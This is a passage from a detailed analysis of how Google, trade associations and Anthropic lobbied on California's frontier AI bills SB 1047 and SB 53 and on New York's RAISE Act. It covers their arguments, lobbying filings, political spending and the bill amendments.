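NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups told Newsom that the bill was fundamentally flawed because it "regulates model development instead of misuse". They argued that no amendment could fix this and that the legislature was already advancing other bills to hold bad actors responsible. CalChamber's coalition objected to the computing threshold, arguing that size is a poor measure of risk and that the law would therefore burden responsible developers of large models but miss a small model built for malicious purposes.

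In March the bill also covered models that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. CCIA and its co-signers reasonably asked how a developer would know whether its model qualified. Wiener's later $100 million cost threshold made the scope easier to work out, but NetChoice's coalition objected to this too. The bill based the cost on average market prices for cloud computing, and the coalition pointed out that an average is hard to calculate because large customers negotiate private discounts.

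A scientist from a San Diego weather-forecasting company made the argument more plainly to the privacy committee. He said a forecast that helps a landowner plan a controlled burn could also help an arsonist choose a dry day. He thought the legislature should punish arson and fraud, not regulate "linear algebra". He acknowledged that the bill would not cover his company's model, but feared its effects on small firms that build on large models.

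Wiener agreed that the state should regulate harmful uses, and mentioned bills on deepfakes and discrimination that did so, but he did not accept that this ruled out regulating development. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said the choice was between waiting for harm, as the law usually does, and trying to prevent harm so severe that everyone in the room would want to avoid it.

I find no good answer to her point in the associations' letters.

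NetChoice and its co-signers observed that nobody had yet misused a foundation model to cause mass casualties, but a preventive law has to apply before the first case. They also quoted research concluding that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot acquire new skills on their own. Even if that were right, it would not rule out a person using a model to help build a weapon.

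Bauer-Kahan said in June that nobody had objected directly to her about the bill's definition of critical harm. By August, CalChamber was complaining that the definition was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns. CalChamber didn't mention the bill's damage threshold, which would have excluded all but the most destructive campaigns.

### A matter for Washington

In all of its letters, CalChamber's coalition argued for federal rules. The signers said that AI models cross state borders and that different testing standards in each state raise companies' costs without making anything safer. They pointed to President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers of the riskiest models to share safety test results with the federal government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was also writing testing guidance, and the coalition wanted California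 to wait for it.

The associations also objected to the rules on cloud computing, where Google had a direct commercial interest. SIIA and its co-signers noted that federal agencies were already developing rules for identifying cloud customers, and warned that California would create similar but different ones. They also found it unclear who "operates" a computing cluster, since one company may own the machines, another the software and a third the rented portion. CalChamber later predicted that customers would leave American cloud providers to protect their privacy. Wiener replied that a provider selling enough capacity to build a massive model should know who is buying it.

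Bauer-Kahan asked Daylami which enforceable federal requirement the bill would contradict, and Daylami named none. She said CalChamber wanted to see what the federal work produced and then decide whether California needed to build on it. Wiener said he had modelled parts of the bill on Biden's order and then faced criticism for it. He added that the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, had just said he expected no significant AI legislation from Congress. The June amendments somewhat reduced the risk of conflict with federal rules. Developers had previously had to follow state guidance, but the amended bill required them only to consider it, along with federal guidance.

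In its veto request, the California Chamber of Commerce cited Biden's executive order as proof that the federal government was acting, and urged Newsom not to let uncertainty about the coming election rush him. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which weakened the associations' argument. The coalition had also said it would support a California executive order or a bill "next year", perhaps based on NIST's standards, and SB 53 gave it an opportunity to do so.

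### Who testified against SB 1047

Daylami and the weather scientist were the main opposition witnesses at the privacy committee on 18 June 2024. Lobbyists for TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group then registered opposition at the microphone. At the judiciary committee on 2 July, Bennett and Stoica were the main speakers, and TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress registered opposition again.

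Nobody spoke for Google at either hearing, though a company could have registered in its own name, as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz did in July. Ari Kagan, a start-up founder testifying for one of the bill's sponsors, said Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised at a summit in Seoul to take steps similar to those in the bill.

Assemblymember Damon Connolly asked the opposition witnesses whether they had signed the voluntary safety commitments and, if not, why. Stoica responded by arguing for research and benchmarks, but as a professor he could hardly explain what a frontier developer had promised. A Google witness could have told the committee what testing the company already did and which of the bill's requirements went further.

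Bauer-Kahan asked why companies that would have to comply with the European Union's AI Act objected to a bill she considered less demanding. Daylami replied that CalChamber had not had time to compare the amended bill with the European law, but that she had heard the California bill went further in some respects. NetChoice's coalition later repeated that claim to Newsom without giving an example.

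### SB 53: narrower objections

The associations were more conciliatory in 2025. CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA took an "oppose unless amended" position and thanked Wiener for his changes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced much of their joint letter in its September analysis.

The trade associations objected first to the $500 million revenue threshold, arguing that a small company could build a dangerous model and that the law should be based on the model's risk. This argument had good support, since Newsom's expert group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Wiener answered that start-ups lacked the resources of "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI", and that smaller frontier developers would still have to make basic disclosures. The objection is a little awkward coming from groups that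 had warned a year earlier about the burden on start-ups. Their proposal would also have placed more of Google's smaller competitors under the same rules as Google.

The joint letter repeated the concern about modified models and asked the legislature to specify that a developer's duties ended once an unrelated company had substantially changed its model. The issue mattered less than it had in 2024, because SB 53 created no new liability for harm.

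The other requests concerned the details of compliance:

- **Secrecy.** The groups feared that disclosures would expose trade secrets or help attackers. The bill allowed redactions and kept assessments of internally used models confidential, but the groups didn't want to have to justify each redaction. They also called quarterly summaries of those assessments unnecessary, without mentioning that a developer could propose another reasonable schedule.
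- **Whistleblowers.** They argued that existing law already protected employees and that the bill created special rules for one industry. Newsom's experts, however, had found the same gap in existing law that SB 1047's whistleblower provision was meant to fill.
- **Penalties.** They objected to a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error and wanted 60 days to correct violations. The $1 million was a maximum, and the amount depended on the severity of the violation.

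Audits had caused the sharpest disagreement in July. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed annual third-party audits from 2030, leaving time for an auditing industry to develop. According to CalMatters, Daylami told the committee that nobody understood the technology better than its developers, and that creating a "cottage industry" of auditors would not improve safety. But outsiders may not want to take a developer's word for its own compliance, which is part of the reason for an audit. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quotes Bauer-Kahan defending the bill by stressing that companies would write their own safety protocols and then have to follow them. The committee approved the bill with the audits by 10 votes to 0, but the audits had been removed by September.

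TechNet's Robert Boykin was the other main opposition witness in July. He worried that the bill would cover small, low-risk tools just because a large developer had made them. CCIA endorsed his testimony and Daylami's. Chamber of Progress said it loved the bill's plan for a public computing cluster but opposed the rest.

The final hearing, on 11 September, was short. Daylami referred members to the joint letter, and TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress aligned themselves with her. A lobbyist for Anthropic registered support. Again, nobody spoke for Google. The committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms were not taking a position. According to CalMatters, he said he couldn't speak for them and added that "they weren't here today". The committee passed the bill 12 to 1.

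### The RAISE Act

The associations' campaign in New York left fewer records than the one in California. Two industry objections are known. The complaint that the restrictions were too broad was stronger against the original RAISE Act than against SB 53, because the New York bill banned unreasonably risky releases. The objection that the bill would conflict with federal policy was weaker, since Congress had passed no law on frontier models for it to contradict.

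CalChamber also used New York's RAISE Act to argue against audits in California. In her July 2025 testimony, Daylami correctly pointed out that the version of the act that had passed did not require them. CCIA endorsed her testimony that day, although it opposed the RAISE Act in New York.

There is no known testimony on the RAISE Act comparable to that in the California transcripts. New York's legislative committees usually vote on bills without hearing witnesses, and Tech:NYC's most important opportunity to influence the bill came in private talks in December 2025.

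### How far the associations spoke for Google

Members' dues help pay for this kind of lobbying, and associations consult their members about it. Daylami told the privacy committee in July 2025 that CalChamber was discussing SB 53 with its members and that some had raised concerns. CalChamber said in its floor alert on SB 1047 that many members had signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments, as Google had. Google had so much at stake that it probably had some say in what TechNet or CCIA told legislators.

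Chamber of Progress rejects that inference about itself. It says that its corporate partners have no vote on or veto over its positions, and that it does not speak for individual companies. This is a good reason not to present its letters as Google's, but it is weaker evidence that Google had no influence, because a partner without a vote can still offer advice, supply arguments or stop paying.

A trade association's formal position may differ from Google's. In 2024, TechNet and CCIA opposed SB 1047 outright, while Google registered as "oppose unless amended", so attributing the associations' position to Google would overstate the opposition in its filing. In 2025, Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright while TechNet and CCIA asked for amendments, so Google cannot have agreed fully with all three.

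The trade associations' arguments also differed from Google's. CalChamber's coalition complained in May 2024 about having to send whistleblowers monthly updates, and in 2025 it opposed special whistleblower rules altogether. Google's letter on SB 1047 contained little about whistleblowers. Chamber of Progress even argued that SB 1047 would entrench the largest AI developers, which would have benefited Google.

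A trade association's argument is safest to attribute to Google when Google also made it. Google itself argued that SB 1047 would be burdensome, that conflicting state laws were a danger, and that regulating uses of AI was preferable to regulating models. Its own views on audits, revenue thresholds and the right to correct violations are unknown, because the letters show only what groups representing it wanted.

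## Lobbying filings and political spending

Google's California lobbying reports include what it pays trade associations to lobby for it, a financial tie that the associations' letters leave out. Most published figures for the state come from journalists who added up the quarterly filings.

### The record year of 2024

Google spent nearly $11.9 million on lobbying in Sacramento in 2024, according to San Jose Inside's *Lobbyists Spent More Than $500M in Sacramento Last Year*. CalMatters found that this was more than Google had spent there in the previous 20 years combined. Google reported $10.7 million of that between July and September, a company record, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). It had averaged about $261,000 per quarter in the first half of the year.

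The Assembly amended and passed SB 1047 in that same quarter, and Newsom vetoed it the day before the quarter ended. Most of the $10.7 million, however, went toward opposing two other bills, which would have made large platforms pay for news. Google paid $7 million to the trade association CCIA and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. Both groups ran television and social media advertisements against the two bills, CalMatters reported. Senator Steve Glazer estimated that his bill alone would have raised $500 million a year. In August Google settled for a deal worth far less, including $55 million over five years for a local newsroom fund.

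Without those two payments, Google's spending for the quarter comes to about $950,000. That is still over three times its quarterly average earlier that year, so Google probably lobbied harder that summer on something besides news. The money covered more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several state agencies. Even if all of it had gone to SB 1047, the bill would account for less than a tenth of the record total. Some of it must have gone elsewhere, since Google was also fighting a bill on privacy settings in web browsers.

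Wiener's impression fits these numbers. He called Google a leading voice against SB 1047 but told CalMatters that inside the Capitol "it was not a tidal wave of activity". He said Google's efforts were more visible online and on social media. His account is fairly credible because he had little reason to play down pressure from a company that had opposed his bill.

Some later coverage omitted the distinction. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reports that Google spent $10 million in 2024 to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism. Because the article lists the AI regulations first, a reader could easily conclude that they were the main target.

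Google's $7 million payment made up about 95% of the nearly $7.4 million in California lobbying that CCIA reported that year. CCIA had signed its first letter against SB 1047 in March, months before the payment, so the payment can't explain its opposition. Still, an association that receives so much from one company has good reason to listen to that company on other bills. Google and CCIA both had to report the payment, so their combined total of about $19.3 million counts the $7 million twice.

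Google also wrote cheques totalling $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September 2024, an average of about $2,700 each, while SB 1047 was on Newsom's desk. The legislators had already voted on the bill and Newsom was not among the recipients, so the cheques are poor evidence that Google was trying to stop it. Google could have had other reasons to donate, such as expecting to lobby the same people the next year.

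### Spending in 2025

Google's lobbying total for 2025 was more than $3.5 million, according to CalMatters. That was far below 2024 but still high for the company.

Most of Google's 2025 spending on lobbying in California appears to have come in the second half of the year, when legislators settled the final wording of SB 53 and passed it. In September 2025, The Markup reported that Google had disclosed nearly $700,000 so far that year. Companies don't file their third-quarter reports until October, so that figure presumably covers January to June. If so, Google spent around $2.8 million from July to December.

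That is suggestive, but there were many other bills to lobby on. Legislators have considered more than 50 bills regulating AI since the session began in December 2024, and several of the most contested, including two on AI companions, came to a vote in the same weeks as SB 53. According to CalMatters, Google described its lobbying as concerning "technology budget funding and generative artificial intelligence". SB 53 would fit that description, as would dozens of other bills, and the description is incomplete because Google also lobbied on browser privacy and social media that year.

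The table compares the four companies' reported lobbying in California, using figures from CalMatters and San Jose Inside.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Nearly $11.9 million | Over $3.5 million |
| Meta | Nearly $366,000 from July to September; full-year total not established | At least $4.6 million |
| OpenAI | Nearly $140,000 | Over $155,000 |
| Anthropic | None reported | Over $200,000 |

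A company's spending is a poor indicator of how openly it opposed SB 53. OpenAI spent less than a twentieth of what Google did in 2025, yet it wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* names Meta and OpenAI among the most vocal opponents and describes massive late-session lobbying spending, but it doesn't mention Google.

The San Francisco Public Press, citing state records, says Anthropic spent $200,000 to influence SB 53. But California filings don't break down spending by bill, and CalMatters reports about the same amount for all of Anthropic's lobbying in the state.

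Searches turned up no lobbying total for Google in 2026. Such a total would reveal little about its lobbying on SB 53, which was already law. The main dispute in Sacramento that summer was over data centres, and Ortiz and Johnson (2026) found in *The data center backlash is here* that the utility Pacific Gas & Electric was outspending the technology companies.

### What a filing shows

The Markup found that Google registered to lobby on 17 bills in 2025, including one that would have put warning labels on social media and another that dealt with algorithms that make decisions about health care. Google's filings for that year also listed its overall spending and its payments to other groups.

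The filings did not give Google's position on any of the 17 bills. The Markup looked for public statements elsewhere and found one, on a bill about online age verification. On the other 16, the public could see that Google was lobbying but not what it wanted. The public also could not tell how much Google spent on each bill. The $700,000 total averages about $41,000 a bill, but Google might have spent half of it on one bill and almost nothing on some of the others. California does not require companies to report which lobbyist worked on which bill, or which offices the lobbyists visited.

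The Markup does not list all 17 bills or mention SB 53, so its article does not show whether Google registered to lobby on SB 53. The state's lobbying database should have the answer, but California Target Book, a political data service, warns that filings give a bill's number without the legislative session. Because the legislature reuses numbers, a filing that lists "SB 53" could refer to an older bill on another subject.

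By September 2025, Google had reported paying CalChamber almost $100,000 and TechNet $2,500 to lobby that year. Google was therefore paying CalChamber while the association led the business coalition seeking amendments to SB 53.

It is less clear whether Google's money supported work on SB 53, AB 566, both or neither. CalChamber lobbyist Ronak Daylami testified in July 2025 on SB 53 and against AB 566, the browser privacy bill. CalChamber's spokesperson declined to answer The Markup's question about the payments.

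TechNet's case is different because Google paid it only $2,500. TechNet and Chamber of Progress each reported nearly $200,000 of lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, and CCIA reported $60,000, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. Google's payment was little more than 1% of TechNet's total. Google may have supported TechNet in other ways, but this payment alone is no evidence that Google was directing the group's work. CCIA's lower spending in 2025 also suggests that its much larger 2024 budget was a one-off that Google funded as part of its campaign against the news bills.

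### AB 566 and the small-business petition

AB 566 is the best-documented case of Google opposing a California bill without publicly saying so. The bill required web browsers to offer a setting that tells every website not to share or sell the user's personal information. Browsers such as Firefox and DuckDuckGo already had this setting. Google makes Chrome, the most widely used browser, and earns much of its money from advertising that relies on that information.

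In April 2025, Google emailed small-business owners on one of its mailing lists and asked them to sign a petition against AB 566. The email warned that the bill would hurt their ability to reach customers through online ads. Navah Hopkins, a recipient in Rhode Island, told The Markup that the message was intentionally misleading. The petition came from the Connected Commerce Council and did not carry Google's name. The council is a lobbying group that presents itself as a voice for small businesses and lists Google and Amazon as funders.

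The bill's author, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, learned of the emails only when a reporter asked him about them. Google did not report paying the council to lobby in California, so searching its payments to other groups would not have uncovered the petition. The Markup found out about it from people who had received the emails.

The campaign's effect is unclear. Lowenthal's office told The Markup that it had received no signatures from small-business owners. Before the final vote, Lowenthal delayed the bill's effective date to 2027 and added liability protections for browser companies, but he attributed the changes only to "colleagues and stakeholders". CalChamber was openly lobbying against the bill at the same time and may have had more influence.

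Google had emailed small businesses about a similar bill in 2024. The Markup credits Google with blocking that bill, which seems too strong. In his veto message, Newsom objected that no major mobile operating system offered such a setting and that developers should address design questions before regulators do. Google may have encouraged that view, but its emails don't show that it did.

Google used this method in Sacramento on a privacy bill, and there is no comparable evidence that it used the method against the frontier AI bills SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The method would also have been harder to apply to SB 53, because small businesses that buy Google ads had much less at stake in a bill about the largest AI developers.

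### Google's filings in New York

The best evidence that Google itself lobbied on the RAISE Act comes from two Bloomberg Government news reports published on 3 December 2025, while the bill was awaiting Hochul's decision. *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) says that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) uses data from the state's ethics and lobbying commission and found that a handful of large technology companies had increased their spending on AI policy since 2023. Anthropic registered to lobby in New York for the first time in July 2025, the month after the bill passed.

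The claim that Alphabet concentrated its spending on "bills like the RAISE Act" is important because the public case against Google in New York had until then relied on what associations with ties to it did. But that category is vague, and the claim probably reflects which bills Alphabet's reports listed, not a separate sum for each.

Searches found no spending amounts for Alphabet or Meta, and no names of their lobbyists or the officials those lobbyists contacted. The commission's public database should contain these details, but it won't show which side Alphabet took. Montana, Colorado, Nebraska, Wisconsin and Idaho require lobbyists to report their position on a bill, according to Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026). The group, which campaigns for open government, was backing a 2026 bill to add the same requirement in New York.

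### Advertising against the RAISE Act

Other organisations paid for the advertising campaign against the RAISE Act. The largest known spender was the American Innovators Network, which is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York in 2025. One contract promised "grassroots mobilization" through social media, petitions and community outreach.

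The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. It spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements about the act, which appeared more than six million times, and roughly the same on Facebook. Some of the Facebook advertisements supplied a form letter to send to the governor. Google and Meta only sold the advertising space, which is not evidence of either company's view of the bill.

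The AI Alliance ran a smaller advertising campaign. Field (2025) estimated in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that the Alliance spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on it in the month before Hochul signed the act, and that the campaign may have reached more than two million people. Google's membership of the Alliance is uncertain, so these advertisements can't be attributed to Google either.

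Transformer reported that Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, both backed by Google, asked Hochul to veto the bill. Their requests link Google more closely to the campaign than the advertisements do, but there is no evidence that Google paid for them.

The bill's sponsors mostly blamed investors. Senator Andrew Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he felt a lot of pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations, and named Andreessen Horowitz. Assemblymember Alex Bores had sent early drafts to the top AI companies and said that some had engaged with them in detail. He complained in particular about Californian venture capital groups that had offered no edits and then spent money to defeat the bill. Neither sponsor singled out Google in these interviews.

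### Leading the Future and Governor Hochul's fundraising

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other business leaders. In April 2026 it had over $51 million on hand after receiving another $25 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). None of these reports lists Google as a donor.

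The committee set out to defeat Bores, who had announced in October 2025 that he was running for Congress. In an interview quoted by Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*, he called the attack "a message to the governor" that she might be next. This is plausible, since Hochul was deciding on his bill and faced re-election in 2026, but it is the interpretation of the candidate under attack.

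The San Francisco Public Press also says Leading the Future campaigned to "champion responsible AI" in New York. Transformer found that phrase in the American Innovators Network's lobbying contract, so the Public Press may have confused two groups with the same backer.

Hochul raised money from both sides while the bill was awaiting her decision. On 3 October 2025, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for her in Manhattan that drew AI experts and software engineers and raised nearly $250,000. She later travelled to San Francisco to raise money with help from Ron Conway, an investor whom the San Francisco Public Press describes as a principal backer of Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC. Tech:NYC represents Google, which links the company indirectly to the trip, but the newspaper reports no contribution from Google to Hochul.

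### Google's own election money

Google's largest known political contribution in this period went to California Leads, a committee set up to spend on California elections. Google and Meta each gave it $5 million in 2025, CalMatters reported, and the only other donor was Conway's firm, SV Angel. Google's contribution was more than it spent on lobbying in the state that year. One of the committee's operatives is Nathan Click, a longtime adviser to Newsom. The committee claims that its donors don't help choose candidates or strategy, according to *Woke up the sleeping giant* (2026), a Politico article.

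California Leads still had more than $9.5 million at the end of 2025, so it had spent very little by the time SB 53 became law. The money could matter more for later bills. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, argued that such funds frighten even legislators who receive none of the money, because they worry a company will pay for a campaign against them.

In June 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, Google also paid $10,000 to a nonprofit at Wiener's request. California calls this a behested payment and requires disclosure because a company might use one to win an official's goodwill. Wiener's office did not respond to CalMatters' questions. The sum is tiny for Google, and there is no sign that it affected the bill. Meta made 34 such payments that year, totaling $1,245,000, some at Newsom's request.

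Meta spent much more on elections than Google and was more open about its reasons. It put $20 million into a new committee in July 2025 to support California candidates who favour fewer AI regulations. By early 2026 it had given $65 million to two super PACs of its own, one for California and one for several states.

California's 2026 legislative elections attracted even more technology money. Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, calculated that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of contributions to outside groups in those races. Wolffe (2026), in *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election*, put spending by Silicon Valley companies and investors at $50 million or more. Both figures are industry-wide, and the spending came after the votes on all three frontier bills. It could still affect whether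 the next legislature strengthens or weakens SB 53.

Johnson and Kimelman rightly list Google's co-founder Sergey Brin separately from the company. Brin has spent millions of dollars of his own money on California politics and backed two rival candidates for governor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Billionaire Brin Now Bets on Republican to Govern California* (2026). Many wealthy Californians were then fighting a proposed wealth tax, which would have given Brin a personal motive unrelated to frontier AI.

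## How California's bills changed, and whose requests the changes met

Google's filings show that it lobbied in Sacramento but not what it asked for. Comparing each change to SB 1047 and SB 53 with the letters that preceded it provides more evidence, but little about Google's own requests, because so few of its statements on either bill are public. This section therefore compares the changes with what the trade associations and Anthropic requested, and considers how each change would have affected a company like Google.

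### The June 2024 rewrite of SB 1047

The Assembly privacy committee made the first big changes on 18 June 2024. One concerned the "limited duty exemption", which CalChamber had called a catch-22 because developers had to claim it before training a model. In its analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted this objection and agreed that the timing was confusing. But the staff thought that a bill based on the idea that very large models are risky shouldn't fully exempt some of them. The committee abolished the exemption and kept the duties, which left developers with fewer ways to avoid them than before CalChamber's objection.

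The committee limited the shutdown duty to models and copies that the developer controls, and let developers build the shutdown capability into their hardware instead of the model. This answered the complaint about open models but gave Google little, since a company that keeps its models on its own machines would still have had to be able to shut them down.

The staff also partly supported the associations' complaint about modified models. The bill held the original developer responsible until someone else had used 3 × 10^25 operations to train the model further, nearly a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill. Much less training can change how a model behaves. The staff cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, and OpenAI's guidance that behaviour begins to shift after roughly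 200,000. The first figure is 65 million times the second. The staff doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a range, but the committee left the problem to the proposed Frontier Model Division, which could have changed the threshold from 2027.

Other June changes made the bill stricter. The old text told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The staff thought this might only require developers to try, so the committee replaced it with a ban. The committee also replaced an optional scheme for accrediting auditors with compulsory third-party audits from 2028. It rewrote the definition of a developer because the old one left out computing clusters, and a company might have avoided the bill by training models on its own cluster. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so this change closed a possible loophole for it.

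The committee's analysis lists 19 organisations opposed to the bill and two more opposed unless amended. Google is on neither list, which suggests that it registered its position after these changes. It may still have made requests in private.

### Anthropic's letter of July 2024

On 23 July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a "support if amended" letter. The company said it would support the bill only if legislators made all of its requested changes (Anthropic, 2024). Because the letter lists each change, it is the best document for checking whether a developer's requests made it into the bill.

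Anthropic objected mainly that SB 1047 would have let the state sue a developer over the adequacy of its safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol", before any harm had occurred. It thought nobody yet knew enough to set standards for these frameworks. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own framework, which was less than a year old, and applying it to a product for the first time had still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic thought a state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily require the wrong tests.

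Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would write and publish its own framework, and the state would act before harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow its framework, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the framework when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A company would share liability if its poor framework had materially contributed to the catastrophe, even if someone else had misused the model.

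Anthropic differed on this last part from the trade associations, which wanted liability to rest with the user. It argued that a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using a laptop, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help one. That seems right for a model on the developer's own servers, and less so for an open model whose safeguards a user can remove.

The letter doesn't address a weakness of deterrence. A company can lose only what it owns, and a catastrophe that kills thousands of people could cost far more than a young AI company is worth. The threat of damages would therefore restrain a start-up less than it would restrain Google, which has enormous assets. This is one reason to want some enforcement before harm occurs.

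### What Wiener accepted in August

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August, about three weeks after Anthropic's letter. Calvin described the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. They included several that Anthropic had requested. The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division, removed the penalty of perjury and dropped the uniform price schedules. They also made the quality of a developer's framework relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care, and required developers to publish redacted frameworks instead of filing them with the division.

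Anthropic got part of what it wanted on several other points:

- The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still ask a court for an order in other cases.
- Developers had to specify their tests before releasing a model, no longer before training it.
- The bill stopped naming deletion of a model as a remedy. Anthropic had wanted the law to allow a few highly secure copies to survive.
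- Someone who modified a model took on a developer's duties only after spending $10 million on further training. Anthropic had asked for $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.
- Contractors could use the developer's internal reporting process and no longer needed their own, but they kept their whistleblower protection.

Wiener refused to extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days. He also kept the customer checks for cloud companies and the catch-all category of comparably grave harms, and he did not limit whistleblower protection to reports of false statements and breaches of a company's framework. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes a statement in which he acknowledged that nobody had got everything they asked for but said he had addressed the industry's core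 concerns.

Eliminating the Frontier Model Division was also less of a concession than it looked. According to Calvin, its three most important jobs, which were updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors, went to the existing Government Operations Agency. The board that oversaw this work grew from five members to nine, and the rules for auditors, previously only guidance, became binding. In its August letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) complained that the auditing rules and the agency's powers still allowed some enforcement before harm occurred. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) also describes the transfer of authority to the agency.

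Anthropic very likely had some influence, given the timing of the changes and how many matched its requests. But CalChamber had also complained about potential criminal liability, and Calvin credits the removal of the price schedules to start-ups and larger companies without naming any. Even the change on reasonable care drew partly on the June version, which required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions that weighed the rigour of a developer's framework. The August text partly moved that idea into the law itself.

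Removing the price schedules would have benefited Google both as a developer and as a cloud company. The customer checks, which directly affected its cloud business, stayed in the bill even though Anthropic and CalChamber's coalition had objected to them. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still called the checks "industry-killing" in its September veto request. OpenAI (2024) also sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill on 21 August, six days after he announced the amendments.

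### The arguments Newsom adopted

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) took up two of the opponents' arguments. He said that size is a poor measure of danger, as CalChamber's coalition had argued for months. This argument favours a broader law, since a small model that can cause a catastrophe ought to be covered too, but Newsom used it against the bill without proposing a better threshold. He also objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, which is close to the associations' demand that the state regulate uses instead of models.

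Newsom rejected the argument that California should leave regulation to Washington. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. OpenAI's letter had favoured federal regulation, and Google had warned about a patchwork of state laws. Like the associations, Newsom pointed to the testing guidance that federal officials were writing, but he treated it as a source of evidence for a state law. He also endorsed safety protocols and "proactive guardrails", so he didn't accept NetChoice's view that regulating development was a mistake no amendment could fix.

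Newsom's veto message doesn't discuss liability for other people's misuse, open models, shutdown, audits or the cloud rules, topics that took up much of the associations' letters. He may have agreed with those complaints without repeating them, but it would be an overstatement to call the message a victory for the associations' whole case. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

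### The expert group and the turn to transparency

Newsom had asked for a law based on evidence, and the group he convened after the veto gave legislators a basis for one. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. They took public comments on a draft report in March 2025. In June they published the final version, which did not endorse any particular bill.

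The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the report at length in its July 2025 analysis of SB 53. The experts cited tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking caused cancer, and energy companies whose internal simulations had predicted lasting damage. They concluded that a government first needs to know what companies know. Their approach became known as "trust but verify". They recommended that developers disclose their risks and precautions, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers who report dangers that aren't illegal. They also wanted outsiders to evaluate models, because developers alone don't fully understand the technology.

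The report changed the argument in Sacramento. The two sides had fought in 2024 over whether the state should be able to stop a release, but in 2025 they argued mostly over what the experts had recommended. The associations cited the report's warnings against thresholds based on a developer's size and against publishing details of specific vulnerabilities, while the committee's staff cited its passages on outside evaluation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the previous bill's "prescriptive technical mandates".

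The experts' evidence included Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which Google reported that the model had passed an early warning threshold and that versions in the following months might reach the level at which a model significantly assists with major cyberattacks. The committee's staff cited this voluntary disclosure, along with a similar passage from OpenAI, to argue that developers already measure their models against such thresholds and should have to disclose them. Wiener agreed to the amendment.

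SB 53 ended up much closer to Anthropic's July 2024 proposal than SB 1047 was. It requires developers to follow their own frameworks but sets no standard for those frameworks. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, a deadline Wiener had refused in 2024. SB 53 gives Google and other developers the freedom Anthropic had asked for, but it leaves out the rule on shared liability after a catastrophe that Anthropic had offered in return.

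### The rise and fall of the audit requirement

Audits are the clearest example of a provision that was added to SB 53, met opposition and was removed. The Senate passed the bill in May 2025, when it covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the disclosure rules in the Assembly. His 8 July version would have required developers to describe how they used outside assessors, but not to undergo an audit.

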